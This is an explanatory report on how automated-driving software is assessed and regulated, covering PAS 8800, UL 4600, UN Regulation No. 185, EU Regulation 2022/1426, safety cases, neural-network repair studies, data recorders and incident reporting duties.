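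PAS 8800 extends SOTIF (ISO 21448) with a causal model of where functional insufficiencies come from in learned software. It also covers software outside SOTIF's scope, such as ISO's example of an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance. The controller does not interpret a traffic scene, so SOTIF does not apply to it.

A network can meet its own requirements while the car is still unsafe, for instance if the network detects a worker in time but the planner brakes too late. ISO/TS 5083, a voluntary technical specification published in 2025, covers the whole ADS. Chen and colleagues describe it as an overarching framework, aimed particularly at Levels 3 and 4, that builds on ISO 26262 for vehicles with no driver as a fallback and incorporates SOTIF principles. Annex B of ISO/TS 5083 applies PAS 8800 to automated driving. In *AI and Functional Safety*, Simkin (2023) listed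 that annex under a title that also includes cybersecurity.

### What is guidance and what is a requirement

Both documents are voluntary. PAS 8800 describes its purpose as guidance, but it also contains general requirements for each activity and a clause on conformity. A company that claims conformity has to meet those requirements.

ISO plans to replace this arrangement with a full international standard in several parts, and it registered the first two projects on 7 October 2026. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define terms and concepts, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will set general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts can add detail for particular methods, such as machine learning. ISO is also preparing a report on applying PAS 8800 to practical cases (ISO, 2026) and another on measurement, *Methods and metrics for evaluating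 road vehicle AI safety* (ISO, 2026). It had published none of these documents by early December 2026.

The binding rules for automated driving apply whether programmers wrote the software or a training program produced it. The EU's AI Act mostly leaves type-approved vehicles to vehicle law, although the Commission has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes new vehicle rules. At the UN, draft guidance from 2023, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, recommends validating AI systems before deployment. It adds that AI updates should not significantly change certified functions without new certification. WMG's *Guidance proposal for AI Dataset Assessment for Automated Driving Systems* (2025) put the assessment of training data before the UN's experts too, as a suggestion for guidance. (WMG is a department of the University of Warwick.)

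### Repairing a network without breaking it

PAS 8800 includes retraining among the responses to a problem in the field. A careful company would want the retrained network to detect the worker it missed without losing anybody it already detects. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), mostly from the technology company Fujitsu, tested how feasible this is in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*. They used a network that sorts pictures of cars into seven classes. It was intended for security rather than driving, but the problem of regressions is the same.

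The team did not retrain the network. Its method searches for the weights that matter to the wrong answers and leaves the others alone. For each weight, it measures a backward impact (how strongly the weight affects the error) and a forward impact (how large a signal passes through it). It ranks the weights by each measure, once for pictures the network got wrong and once for pictures it got right, and keeps the top of each list. The suspicious weights are:

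*W* = (*B*<sub>wrong</sub> ∩ *F*<sub>wrong</sub>) \ (*B*<sub>right</sub> ∩ *F*<sub>right</sub>)

These weights rank high on both measures for the wrong answers, but not on both for the right ones. An optimiser then tries new values for them. The score rises for each picture the model now gets right and falls for each one it newly gets wrong. In the strictest setting, a single new error reduces the score to zero.

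The dataset had 10,186 pictures, and the team tried 66 combinations of settings with ten runs each. There were three repair tasks:

| Repair task | Overall accuracy preserved? | Every previously correct picture in the target class preserved? | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly hidden cars | Yes | No | Not free of regressions |
| Front and back views | Yes | Yes | Small |
| Front and back views that became more common after training | Yes | Yes | Smaller still |

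Stronger protection against regressions also meant fewer repairs. When the team required no regressions on either the training or the test pictures, the method typically repaired one picture or none. Some settings left the weights almost unchanged, which avoids regressions but fixes nothing. Nakagawa and colleagues add that a repair can use only known pictures, so nobody can guarantee that it won't cause regressions on new ones.

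Partly hidden cars were the hardest case because objects can hide a car in many ways. This is discouraging for driving, where people often step out from behind parked cars. But the result comes from one network and one simplified repair method, and the team searched the settings by hand.

### End-to-end driving and Japan's proposal

The tests for the missed worker relied on a boundary between detection and planning. An end-to-end system may not have that boundary, because a single model maps sensor input to a driving path or to steering and braking commands. Developers train the model largely on recorded human driving.

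Japan raised the subject of learned driving software at the UN working group on automated driving in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), its paper acknowledges that these systems can respond flexibly to traffic and are cheaper to deploy because they depend less on high-definition maps. The paper also raises concerns that it is hard to see how the model decides, to reproduce its behaviour, and to analyse root causes after an accident.

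Japan suggests that the group identify the key issues, discuss them, including whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and then consider amending the rules based on its conclusions. The paper imposes no duties. The group expects to submit intermediate drafts of its next amendments by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs, so special requirements for end-to-end systems are probably years away.

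A model with fixed weights usually gives the same or nearly the same answer to the same input, but to reproduce an error, an investigator also needs the exact camera data, the timing and anything the model had stored from earlier moments. Some models draw random numbers while planning, and the investigator would need those too.

### Experiments on end-to-end failures

Some end-to-end models also output the objects they detect, which helps researchers distinguish perception errors from planning errors. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues at the University of Stuttgart and Mercedes-Benz did this for two published models, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, using a simulator with realistic images of impending collisions. In 95.9% of DiffusionDrive's collisions, the model had detected the road user it hit.

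That figure suggests that the fault lies in planning but does not prove it. An object counted as detected if the model's recall for it was at least 0.5 at distances of 5 to 35 metres, so a flickering detection, like the one in the Tempe crash, could still count. The team's figures also imply that DiffusionDrive crashed in about 30% of the runs where it detected the object and only 17% of those where it missed it. Most of the misses involved stationary objects, and none of those misses led to a crash. The model may have detected these objects some of the time, or its planner may use internal signals that never appear in the list of detections. In either case, the list does not fully show what information the planner had.

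The repair is stronger evidence. The team copied each model's planning part and gave the copy a simple map of the scene instead of camera pictures. A search program then steered another car into the path the copy planned. For each scene, a separate calculation looked for a safe escape, and the team discarded the 15% of scenes in which no path could clear the other car by 4 metres after a one-second reaction delay. The team then turned 50 scenes per model into realistic video and retrained only the planning part on these scenes mixed with normal driving.

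| Model | Collision rate before | Collision rate after |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | 28.0% | 12.2% |
| DiffusionDrive | 37.5% | 19.2% |

Since perception did not change, the improvement shows that better planning could prevent many of these collisions. Planning may not have been the only cause, because a more cautious planner can also compensate for weak perception. The results come from simulation, and according to the paper, the retraining "largely" preserved normal driving, so it may have made some normal driving worse.

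The scenes also worked best on the model they came from. When the team trained DiffusionDrive on SparseDrive's scenes, its collision rate fell by 6.7 percentage points instead of 18.3. A shared library of dangerous scenes would therefore help some manufacturers more than others.

Other experiments changed what training rewards. *DriveSafer* (2026) added penalties for unsafe driving to the training objective and used safety guidance while the model was driving. Together, these measures cut catastrophic failures on NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, by 48%, but the combined figure does not show how much the penalties contributed.

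Designers can also divide a system into parts so that faults are easier to trace. *AgentMoT* (2026) combines several driving models with a component that chooses among them and a set of programmed skills. The full system drove 90% of 60 simulated routes without losing a point. When a run fails, the developers attribute the error to a model's own driving, the choice of model, a later decision or the execution of a skill, and they separately record events caused by the scenario itself. If a skill was at fault, an AI coding agent proposes a change to its code and people review it. If a model was at fault, the developers know which one to retrain but still have to find out what was wrong with its training.

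### Is it enough to test the behaviour?

One reply to Japan's concerns is that regulators can judge a model without understanding how it works, just as a driving examiner judges candidates by how they drive. NEDO, a Japanese public agency that funds industrial research, has published a proposal that treats the driving function as a black box, whether programmers wrote it or a training program produced it, and tests it in simulation against known and unknown risk scenarios. METI's *E2Eに係る安全性評価方法の確立事業* (2026), a project plan from Japan's economy ministry, likewise says that safety has to be verified statistically, through driving tests and similar means. The ministry also says that no evaluation method is established yet.

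The reply is convincing in principle as an approach to approval, because enough representative driving could show that a model crashes rarely, which a plausible explanation of how it works would not. But the statistics need detailed records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either allows or overrides a planned movement. In their example, it makes 50,000 decisions and four errors, of which two are unnecessary interventions and two are missed dangers. If the log records only "four errors", an assessor cannot rule out that all four were missed dangers. The paper shows that such coarse records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

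After a crash, investigators could still use behavioural tests to replay the scene with the kneeling worker, vary the posture, light and distance, and learn that the van misses people below a certain height at dusk. But Salako and Muhammad point out that an intervention changes what happens next, so a safe outcome after braking does not prove that braking was necessary. Investigators have to simulate the outcome without the braking, and the result depends on their model of how other people would have reacted.

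*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a diagnostic tool for automated heavy vehicles that works from the incident recording alone, without replay. The paper draws on earlier studies of bugs in driving and robotics software, one of which found that a failure often spans several communicating components even when the correction is in a single file. With an end-to-end model, there is no such file to correct.

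Much research on debugging also uses "explanation" in a modest sense. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) cites an analysis of an automated race car's crash that traced perception outputs, planner decisions, the car's motion and the surroundings in order. The NTSB's table for the Tempe crash is a similar record, but an end-to-end model may not produce the intermediate outputs needed for one. *CorrectAD* (2025) groups an end-to-end planner's simulated collisions by cause, using a language model to summarise descriptions of the failures. Developers can use these groups to decide what sort of scene to add to the training set, but a description of the scene does not identify the error in training.

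The company needs to know the cause of an error to decide where else to look, although a defender of behavioural testing could argue that retraining may be enough for the van's next encounter with a kneeling worker. If the training set lacked kneeling people, the company should search for other rare postures. If one group of annotators labelled workers as equipment, it should check everything else that group labelled, including people in wheelchairs. Retraining may not be an option for an outside investigator, since the repair by Seyam and colleagues depended on access to the planner's weights, which an investigator may not have.

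## What must a manufacturer prove before the software may drive?

Tests cannot cover every situation a driverless van will meet, such as a road worker kneeling in its path. The manufacturer therefore has to argue from limited evidence that the software is safe enough. The newest rules call for a safety case, a structured account of that argument and its evidence. Countries differ over who reviews the safety case and decides whether the argument holds. In the United States, no federal official has to approve the driving software before the van goes into service.

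### A fragment of a safety case

Suppose a company wants to run its van without a driver on dry city streets, in daylight, at up to 50 km/h. One small branch of its safety case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | At 50 km/h, the van detects a person standing in its lane early enough to stop in at least 999 of 1,000 approaches |
| Argument | The van needs 31 metres to stop: 7 metres during a reaction time of half a second, then 24 metres of braking at 4 m/s². Detection at 40 metres leaves 9 metres to spare |
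| Evidence | Brake tests that confirm the reaction time and deceleration; 3,000 track approaches to dummies, all detected at 40 metres or more |
| Doubt | Every dummy was the size of an adult |

The number of approaches comes from the same 3/*N* rule as for clean mileage. If 3,000 approaches produce no late detection, they support a late-detection rate below one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. The argument connects these measurements to the claim by explaining why 40 metres is enough, which the detection distances alone don't show.

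The doubt is a defeater because the claim could be false for children even if the evidence is accurate. The company could repeat the tests with child-sized dummies. If the van detects the dummy too late in 8 of 1,000 tests, the claim fails for children, and the company has to improve the software or change how the van drives. The van could slow to 30 km/h near schools and rows of parked cars, because it needs only 13 metres to stop at that speed. But the company would then need evidence that the van recognises those places, and that claim would raise its own doubts.

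Evidence also goes out of date. If the company runs the track tests in May and releases new software in September, it needs a reason to believe the May results still apply.

HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023), which covers the approval of low-speed automated vehicles, proposes a report to the regulator that describes the vehicle and its operation, gives evidence from safety analysis, testing and safety management, and explains why the evidence as a whole is sufficient. The manufacturer would submit a safety case for the system, and the operator would submit another for the deployment. This division makes sense for the van because the manufacturer can show that the cameras work when clean, but the operator has to show that someone cleans them.

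### What UL 4600 asks for

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a voluntary American standard for evaluating the safety case of an automated vehicle. It lists topics that the safety case should address, including the limits of sensors, machine learning, maintenance and the behaviour of other road users. Some entries are mandatory, and others are recommendations of different strengths. The lists also include known pitfalls, which can help a team notice omissions such as having tested only with adult dummies. The standard sets no driving test or maximum crash rate.

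The standard calls for an assessment by someone independent of the team that wrote the safety case. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim still holds in use. For the van, one indicator could be the share of real pedestrians it first detects at less than 40 metres. If that share rises above one in 1,000, the company knows which claim has failed, possibly before anyone is hurt.

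A company that follows UL 4600 chooses its own acceptable level of risk. Two companies can therefore both conform even if one accepts a higher crash rate, as long as each justifies its choice.

ISO/TS 5083 also gives guidance on demonstrating safety. It exempts systems that were already in operation or under development when it was published, according to the scope in BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems design verification and validation*.

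### Where the UN rules stand

UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 make the safety case part of vehicle regulation. WP.29, the UN's forum for vehicle rules, voted for both on 24 June 2026, but only the GTR became final at the UN level that day. A six-month objection period for No. 185 began with the UN's notice of 30 July. If objections don't block the regulation, it will be adopted and enter into force on the same day, around 30 January 2027.

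Some reports give an earlier date. *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), from ERTICO, a European partnership for transport technology, gives late July 2026, which is when the objection period began. The formal notice is more authoritative. As of early December 2026, No. 185 is still a draft, and no manufacturer can hold an approval under it.

GTR No. 26 has nearly the same technical content. A November 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) would correct wrong paragraph references and spelling errors in the regulation.

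### The careful driver as a benchmark

The UN's benchmark for an automated driving system (ADS) is a competent and careful human driver, with no numerical limits. The January 2026 draft instead set broad requirements, including one, quoted by Sidley, that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision".

*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes the same difficulty in the older UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping. It separates requirements that a car can pass or fail in a test from general ones that have no metric. For the general ones, a manufacturer needs a convincing argument supported by numbers. The paper treats which collisions a competent driver could prevent as a research question.

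The guidance in No. 157 shows how a manufacturer can describe such a driver in numbers. Its model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge that a car drifting into the lane is a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Deceleration then rises to about 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds.

Suppose the other car is travelling 20 km/h more slowly. The gap shrinks by 6.4 metres before the model driver brakes and by another 3.6 metres before the speeds match, so the driver needs a gap of about 10 metres when the drift becomes noticeable. If the gap is 12 metres, the model driver avoids the collision and the ADS should too. If it is 8 metres, the model driver hits the other car, so a collision by the ADS would not show that it drives worse.

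The result depends on the assumed driver. Adding a quarter of a second to the reaction time increases the necessary gap by 1.4 metres, so a manufacturer could excuse some collisions that were avoidable under the first model. Careful drivers also anticipate hazards, which a model of braking reactions does not capture. For example, a driver who sees a ball roll into the road may slow down before any child appears.

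### Auditing the company and testing the car

A manufacturer must also have a safety management system (SMS), the organisation and processes it uses to manage safety from development until the last car leaves service. According to Sidley, the January draft required periodic independent audits, internal and external. An auditor might ask who can stop a software release, or what happens when a test driver reports pedestrians crossing where the software doesn't expect them. Good procedures for these situations at Uber could have prevented much of what went wrong in Tempe.

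Evidence about the car itself comes from three test environments. In simulation, testers can run a dangerous scene thousands of times with small variations. On a track, they can stage a near-collision using a real vehicle and a dummy. Public roads provide real traffic, but testers cannot safely arrange for a child to run out in front of the car.

Simulation results count only if the simulator is credible, so the manufacturer has to show where it agrees with physical tests and where it doesn't. Suppose the manufacturer repeats 30 simulated braking scenes on a track and finds that the simulator overstates the remaining distance to the dummy by up to 1.5 metres. A simulated stop with 1 metre to spare then doesn't show that the real van would stop in time. The manufacturer also can't use good agreement on dry braking to show that the simulator accurately imitates a camera image in fog.

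The authority reviews the safety case and the test environments, and can ask for demonstrations or further tests. Under No. 185 the reviewer is a type-approval authority, while under the GTR the reviewer depends on the country, as Inside Global Tech explains. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements also apply to authorities that only receive another country's approval. The United Kingdom answered that they apply only to the authority that grants it, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A country that accepts an approval therefore relies on the competence of the foreign authority to which the manufacturer applied.

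### Turning the UN text into decisions

Japan's representative told WP.29 in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. This makes consistent assessment harder, because two competent authorities can read the same safety case differently.

A British paper of September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), found that some requirements in No. 185 have no provision for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions match no requirement. It gave the forum four options for the assessment section: keep, align, simplify or remove it.

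The UN's guidance and interpretation document should reduce such differences, because it explains what evidence can meet each requirement and how to structure a safety case. A version dated 13 November 2026 went to WP.29's session of 16 to 20 November. Regulators and industry also began a series of workshops on 15 October to exchange interpretations and recommend changes.

Another open question is whether a supplier could get an ADS approved separately from any vehicle and sell it to several carmakers. Britain's transport officials and its approval authority, the VCA, see a benefit in avoiding repeated assessments of the same system. But they also point out that the supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and that it would be unclear which company is legally responsible. An ADS tuned for a low car with good brakes may also behave differently in a heavy van, so they suggest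 keeping validation in the vehicle as part of the process.

### What the EU checks

Under the EU's Regulation 2022/1426, which is already binding, the manufacturer must declare that its ADS is free from unreasonable risk and support the declaration with documents. It submits the formal package to the approval authority. It may keep the most sensitive analyses at the company, but must let assessors inspect them there. The manufacturer must keep that material for ten years after production ends.

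Under the regulation, the ADS must not increase risk compared with manual driving, either overall or in any of the safety-relevant scenarios. A van that prevented many rear-end collisions but hit more cyclists could meet the overall requirement and still fail the one for individual scenarios.

The authority then spot-checks the safety concept to see whether the reasoning is understandable and logical, whether the company has built it into the ADS, and whether the validation plans are strong enough and complete. Reading every document would take too long, but a spot check can easily miss a flaw. Suppose a safety case has 2,000 claims and 20 of them rest on bad evidence. An assessor who checks 50 at random has a 60% chance of finding none of the 20. Checking 200 reduces that to 12%. Assessors can do better by concentrating on the most dangerous claims, if they can recognise them.

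Physical tests follow, and the authority must conduct or witness a minimum set. Those that apply depend on where the ADS will drive:

| Situation | Some of the conditions |
|---|---|
| Keeping in lane | At least 5 minutes, with a vehicle close beside and another swerving ahead |
| Pedestrian crossing | Dummy moving at 5 km/h |
| Cyclist crossing | Dummy moving at 15 km/h |
| Vehicle ahead braking | Deceleration of at least 6 m/s² until it stops |
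| Harmless object in the lane, such as a manhole lid | No emergency braking harder than 5 m/s² |

The authority chooses the combinations of speed, position and road curvature. It can also add scenarios, and it tests how the system responds to simulated faults. Simulation may supplement these tests but cannot replace them.

The manufacturer needs a separate certificate for its safety management system (SMS). The certificate lasts up to three years. The authority can check compliance at any time and withdraw the certificate if the manufacturer does not immediately address serious problems. A manufacturer that loses the certificate can also lose its vehicle approvals.

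The EU's yearly limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type is part of a small-series scheme that exempts fully automated vehicles from some ordinary vehicle rules. The European Commission chose automated valet parking as the first use to free from the limit in March 2026, partly because cars with this feature could by then meet the normal UN rules on steering and braking.

Parking systems must not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in their path. The tests use the "smallest relevant object", which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The manufacturer specifies the object's size. If a system cannot reliably detect a crawling toddler, the manufacturer might specify a larger dummy, and the basic tests would not expose the weakness. The authority can demand additional conditions, but it has to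 recognize when they are needed.

### Britain and China

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling it or watching the road ready to intervene. The company behind the vehicle must accept continuing responsibility for how it drives. The Act also makes it a crime, in certain circumstances, to give the authorities false or misleading safety information or to withhold safety information from them, so an executive who signs off a misleading safety case may face prosecution. Much of the Act's detail depends on further regulations.

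The Act requires a statement of safety principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and for road safety in Great Britain to improve as a result. The UN texts describe the human driver in nearly the same words. As of June 2025, the government planned to start the full system in the second half of 2027.

China's GB 44721:2026 is a mandatory national standard, whereas GB/T 44721, the general technical requirements for ADS that China issued in 2024, is only recommended. China planned to add more detail to the GTR's provisions, which would leave less for each manufacturer to define.

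China had already begun approving individual models. In December 2025 its industry ministry conditionally approved two Level 3 cars. One, from Changan, could drive itself in congested traffic on certain roads in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h. The other, from BAIC's Arcfox brand, could do so on certain roads in Beijing at up to 80 km/h.

### Deployment without federal approval in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles to federal standards. According to *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026), those standards do not explicitly address fully driverless systems. A company can therefore put driving software on the road without a federal assessor seeing a safety case, although some states, including California, require permits.

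The safety case would be hard to turn into an American standard. Federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, and a duty to justify the absence of unreasonable risk is neither. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations.

NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety agency, is working on voluntary guidance. Its *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* announces a replacement for guidance from 2017. The agency will publish draft chapters for comment one at a time and combine them later. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the topics may include safety cases, safety management, testing and driverless deployment.

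Makers of unusual vehicles are more likely to need federal permission. A van without a steering wheel may not comply with standards written for human drivers, and its maker then needs an exemption to sell or operate it commercially. One ground for an exemption is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies.

NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency now attaches adjustable operating terms to such exemptions. A company might begin with slow driving in one district and later ask for a larger area or higher speeds. This resembles an approval that expands as evidence accumulates, but a robotaxi that has ordinary controls and meets every standard doesn't need an exemption.

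The need for exemptions may shrink. The Department of Transportation's agenda of July 2026 lists eight rulemakings to adapt ten federal standards to ADS, according to Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026). NHTSA has also begun work on performance requirements for the driving itself. Until it completes them, the situation before deployment is as follows:

| Regime | Who reviews the driving software first | Status in early December 2026 |
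|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Type-approval authority | Draft |
| GTR No. 26 | Depends on national law | Established, but not directly binding |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Type-approval authority or its technical service | Binding |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Government, through authorisation | Law; full system planned for the second half of 2027 |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | Government, through approval of models | Mandatory national standard |
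| US federal rules | Nobody, unless the vehicle needs an exemption | Self-certification; new guidance in preparation |

### Do audits certify paperwork?

A safety case can be long and consistent but still wrong. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's public review concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. They had left many hazards open or unclassified and missed the danger that probably caused the fire. The MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, the British military's manual on aircraft safety cases, still uses Nimrod to teach the common pitfalls.

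Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, raised a similar concern in comments to NHTSA on the draft GTR. It said the comparison with a careful human driver was insufficient without objective criteria, because a manufacturer would not know what to certify and NHTSA would not know what to enforce. It also warned that a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" if the manufacturer alone decided whether its system was safe enough.

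Consumer Reports welcomed the requirement for both a safety management system and a safety case, and noted that the UN text provides for review and confirmatory tests. But it worries that the United States could require the documents without the review. It wants NHTSA or independent experts to check manufacturers' claims, and it wants manufacturers to keep meeting the ordinary safety standards as well. In its December 2024 survey of 2,130 US adults, 59% strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles and 20% somewhat supported one.

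A vision test would work well for some claims. An authority could place child-sized dummies at set distances and publish how many each van detects. Buyers could compare the results, and no company could argue away a poor score.

Manufacturers have good reasons to prefer flexible rules. Vans may use different sensors, such as LiDAR or cameras, and may drive in different places, such as motorways or narrow streets. A single set of tests could favour one design or require evidence irrelevant to another. The global carmakers' association, OICA, praised the UN texts for working under both type approval and self-certification. Siddartha Khastgir, quoted in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), welcomed an approach that does not depend on the technology or the use case.

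The strongest reason for regulators not to rely on fixed tests is that manufacturers can train for them. Volkswagen's diesel cars were programmed to detect the official emissions test and run cleanly during it, but they emitted far more on the road, as American authorities exposed in 2015. Driving software could do badly outside the test even if nobody intended to cheat. If every approval test uses a pedestrian at 5 km/h and a cyclist at 15 km/h, developers will work hardest on those speeds and may overlook a jogger at 10 km/h.

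That is a reason to vary the tests rather than run fewer of them. French proposals published by IRT SystemX (2020) combined an audit with standard tests and tests chosen for the particular use. Under the EU's similar rules, the manufacturer knows the kinds of scenario in advance, but the authority chooses the details. A published minimum set of tests makes it possible to compare cars, and unannounced variations show whether the software can handle more than the tests it was prepared for.

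Tests and audits also find different problems. Track tests could have revealed that Uber's software responded badly to a person with a bicycle, but probably not the weaknesses in how the company managed safety. An audit could have found those weaknesses, but the auditors might have accepted a well-written plan that nobody followed.

The process approach may soon be applied more widely. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed to the UN's experts an AI management system under which authorities would oversee how a company handles its data, models and changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, one advantage is that authorities would not need special AI tests for each product or a new approval for each model update. But even a perfectly documented update process would not by itself show which pedestrians a retrained model misses that the previous version detected.

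## What must be recorded and reported when something goes wrong?

Assessors examine only a sample of claims and scenes before approval, so some weaknesses first appear in traffic. Whether an authority learns of them depends on what the vehicle recorded and which events the company must report. EU law sets binding rules on both recording and reporting for fully automated vehicles. In the United States, a federal order requires named companies to report certain crashes. The UN's reporting scheme is still in a draft regulation.

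Suppose a driverless van is travelling at 40 km/h when it first detects a road worker kneeling beside a manhole, 12 metres ahead. It reacts in 0.3 seconds, brakes at 8 m/s² and stops about one metre short. There is no collision or injury, but the worker was in plain view from 60 metres away, so the van should have detected the worker much earlier.

### Two recorders in the vehicle

An event data recorder (EDR) keeps a few seconds of data around a crash, such as speed, braking, seat belt use and airbag deployment. Under UN Regulation No. 160, which covers these recorders in cars, an airbag deployment or a speed change of more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds triggers a recording. The van's hard braking changes its speed by only about 4 km/h in that time, so an EDR with those triggers saves no data.

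The van's event data recorder might save nothing even if the van hit the worker, because a 2,500 kg van that strikes a 75 kg person at 40 km/h loses little more than 1 km/h in the impact. If the van has a device such as a pop-up bonnet, its activation would also trigger the recorder. In November 2026 the Netherlands proposed a mandate for a new UN group on these recorders. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group would draft requirements for automated vehicles and consider more sensitive triggers, additional data and ways to preserve the data in a fire.

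A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) logs what the automated driving system (ADS) did, whether or not there was a crash. The UN draft requires one, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, an article on a European website about the technology. The EU regulation requires a similar log. The ADS must make an entry when it switches on or off, starts or ends emergency operation, detects a collision, begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, or registers a failure in itself or the vehicle. Each entry has a flag for the type of event, the reason where appropriate, the date, the time and the position. The software version must also be identifiable. The van's log might look like this:

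| Time | Flag | Reason | Position | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16:42:07 | Emergency operation starts | Obstacle ahead | Coordinates of the van | 4.2.1 |
| 16:42:09 | Emergency operation ends | Vehicle stopped | Coordinates of the van | 4.2.1 |

The authority states in the European Commission's model approval certificate whether it has verified the documentation on retrieving the data, checking their integrity and protecting them from manipulation.

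According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom said in October 2026 that the UN text had no provision for recording remote termination, a command from outside the vehicle that disables its automated driving. Without a record of this command, an investigator could mistake a deliberate shutdown for a failure.

### Why the log does not explain a late detection

The two entries show that the van braked hard at 16:42:07, but not why it hadn't slowed down earlier. A dazzled camera, a wrong classification and a planning error would all produce the same log. To tell them apart, an investigator needs much more detailed data:

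| Further log | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Raw camera, LiDAR and radar data | Was the worker visible to the sensors at 60 metres? |
| Detected objects, with class, confidence and time | Did the software notice the worker, and what did it take them for? |
| Predicted and planned paths | Did the planner use the detection? |
| Network weights, map version and sensor calibration | Can the investigator rebuild the same system and replay the scene? |
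| Processor load and message timing | Did a correct detection arrive late? |
| Remote operator's messages and connection status | Did a person influence the decision? |

The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash to tenths of a second because Uber's test car stored this kind of information. A DSSAD does not have to store it, partly because of its volume. Eight cameras that each take 20 uncompressed two-megapixel pictures a second produce about 480 megabytes per second, or nearly 28 terabytes in a 16-hour day. Compression reduces the volume but changes fine details, and a neural network may react differently to the compressed picture.

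A company can instead hold the last minute in temporary memory and save it permanently when something unusual happens, such as hard braking. But if the van had passed half a metre from the worker without detecting them, it would not have braked, and the computer would have overwritten the recording a minute later. Serious misses like this can therefore leave little evidence unless the company also saves recordings at random.

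### What a manufacturer reports in the EU

Part 5 of Annex III to Regulation 2022/1426 sets out the reporting duties of manufacturers with EU approval for a fully automated vehicle. The European Commission's March 2026 amendment did not change these duties. An "occurrence" is any safety-related situation involving a vehicle with an automated driving system (ADS). An occurrence is critical if the ADS was active during a collision that caused an injury requiring medical assistance, damage above "a certain threshold" or an airbag deployment.

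The manufacturer must notify the approval authorities, the market surveillance authorities and the European Commission of critical occurrences "without delay". It has one month to report certain other occurrences that it needs to remedy. Once a year, it sends the authority that granted the approval a broader report, with totals per hour of operation or per kilometre driven. The regulation lists what belongs in each:

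| Occurrence | One-month report | Yearly report |
|---|---|---|
| Critical occurrence known to the manufacturer | Yes | Yes |
| ADS operation outside its operational design domain (ODD) | Yes | Yes |
| Failure to reach a minimal risk condition when necessary | Yes | Yes |
| New safety-relevant scenario | Only if the manufacturer modified the system to address a significant new issue involving unreasonable risk | Yes |
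| Communication or cybersecurity problem | No | Yes |
| ADS failure that leads to a request for an operator's help | No | Yes |
| User error or misuse | No | Yes |
| Maintenance problem or unauthorised modification | No | Yes |

The van's emergency stop is a non-critical occurrence, because that term includes emergency manoeuvres to prevent a collision, so the company does not have to report it immediately. If the company decides that the software's handling of kneeling workers is a newly discovered and serious weakness, and changes the software because of it, it must report within a month. Otherwise the stop belongs in the yearly report, where the authority may see only a rate. If the fleet made 30 emergency stops in 2 million kilometres, the report could give 15 per million kilometres, without showing whether any of the stops were for people or for harmless objects such as plastic bags.

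The yearly report must also show that the ADS performs as well as the manufacturer's pre-sale assessment indicated, that it still meets the regulation, and that the manufacturer has dealt with any significant new problem. The authorities can ask for the data behind a report or notification, but an authority that receives only a rate has little reason to ask about a single stop.

The definitions also leave some cases unclear. Part 5 gives no figure for the damage threshold, and it has no "and" or "or" between the injury criterion and the criterion for damage and airbags. If both had to apply, a collision that killed a pedestrian but left the van undamaged would not be critical. That cannot be the intention, so the sensible reading is "or". A collision that only bruises someone is harder to classify. It isn't critical if the person needs no medical assistance, but it doesn't seem to be non-critical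 either, because a non-critical occurrence is one that has not resulted in an accident, and most people would call a van hitting a person an accident.

### The UN draft and its disputed definitions

UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 also require in-service monitoring and reporting. Connected Automated Driving describes two classes of occurrences, critical and significant. An annex lists reportable occurrences by type of report. No manufacturer has to meet a deadline under either text yet.

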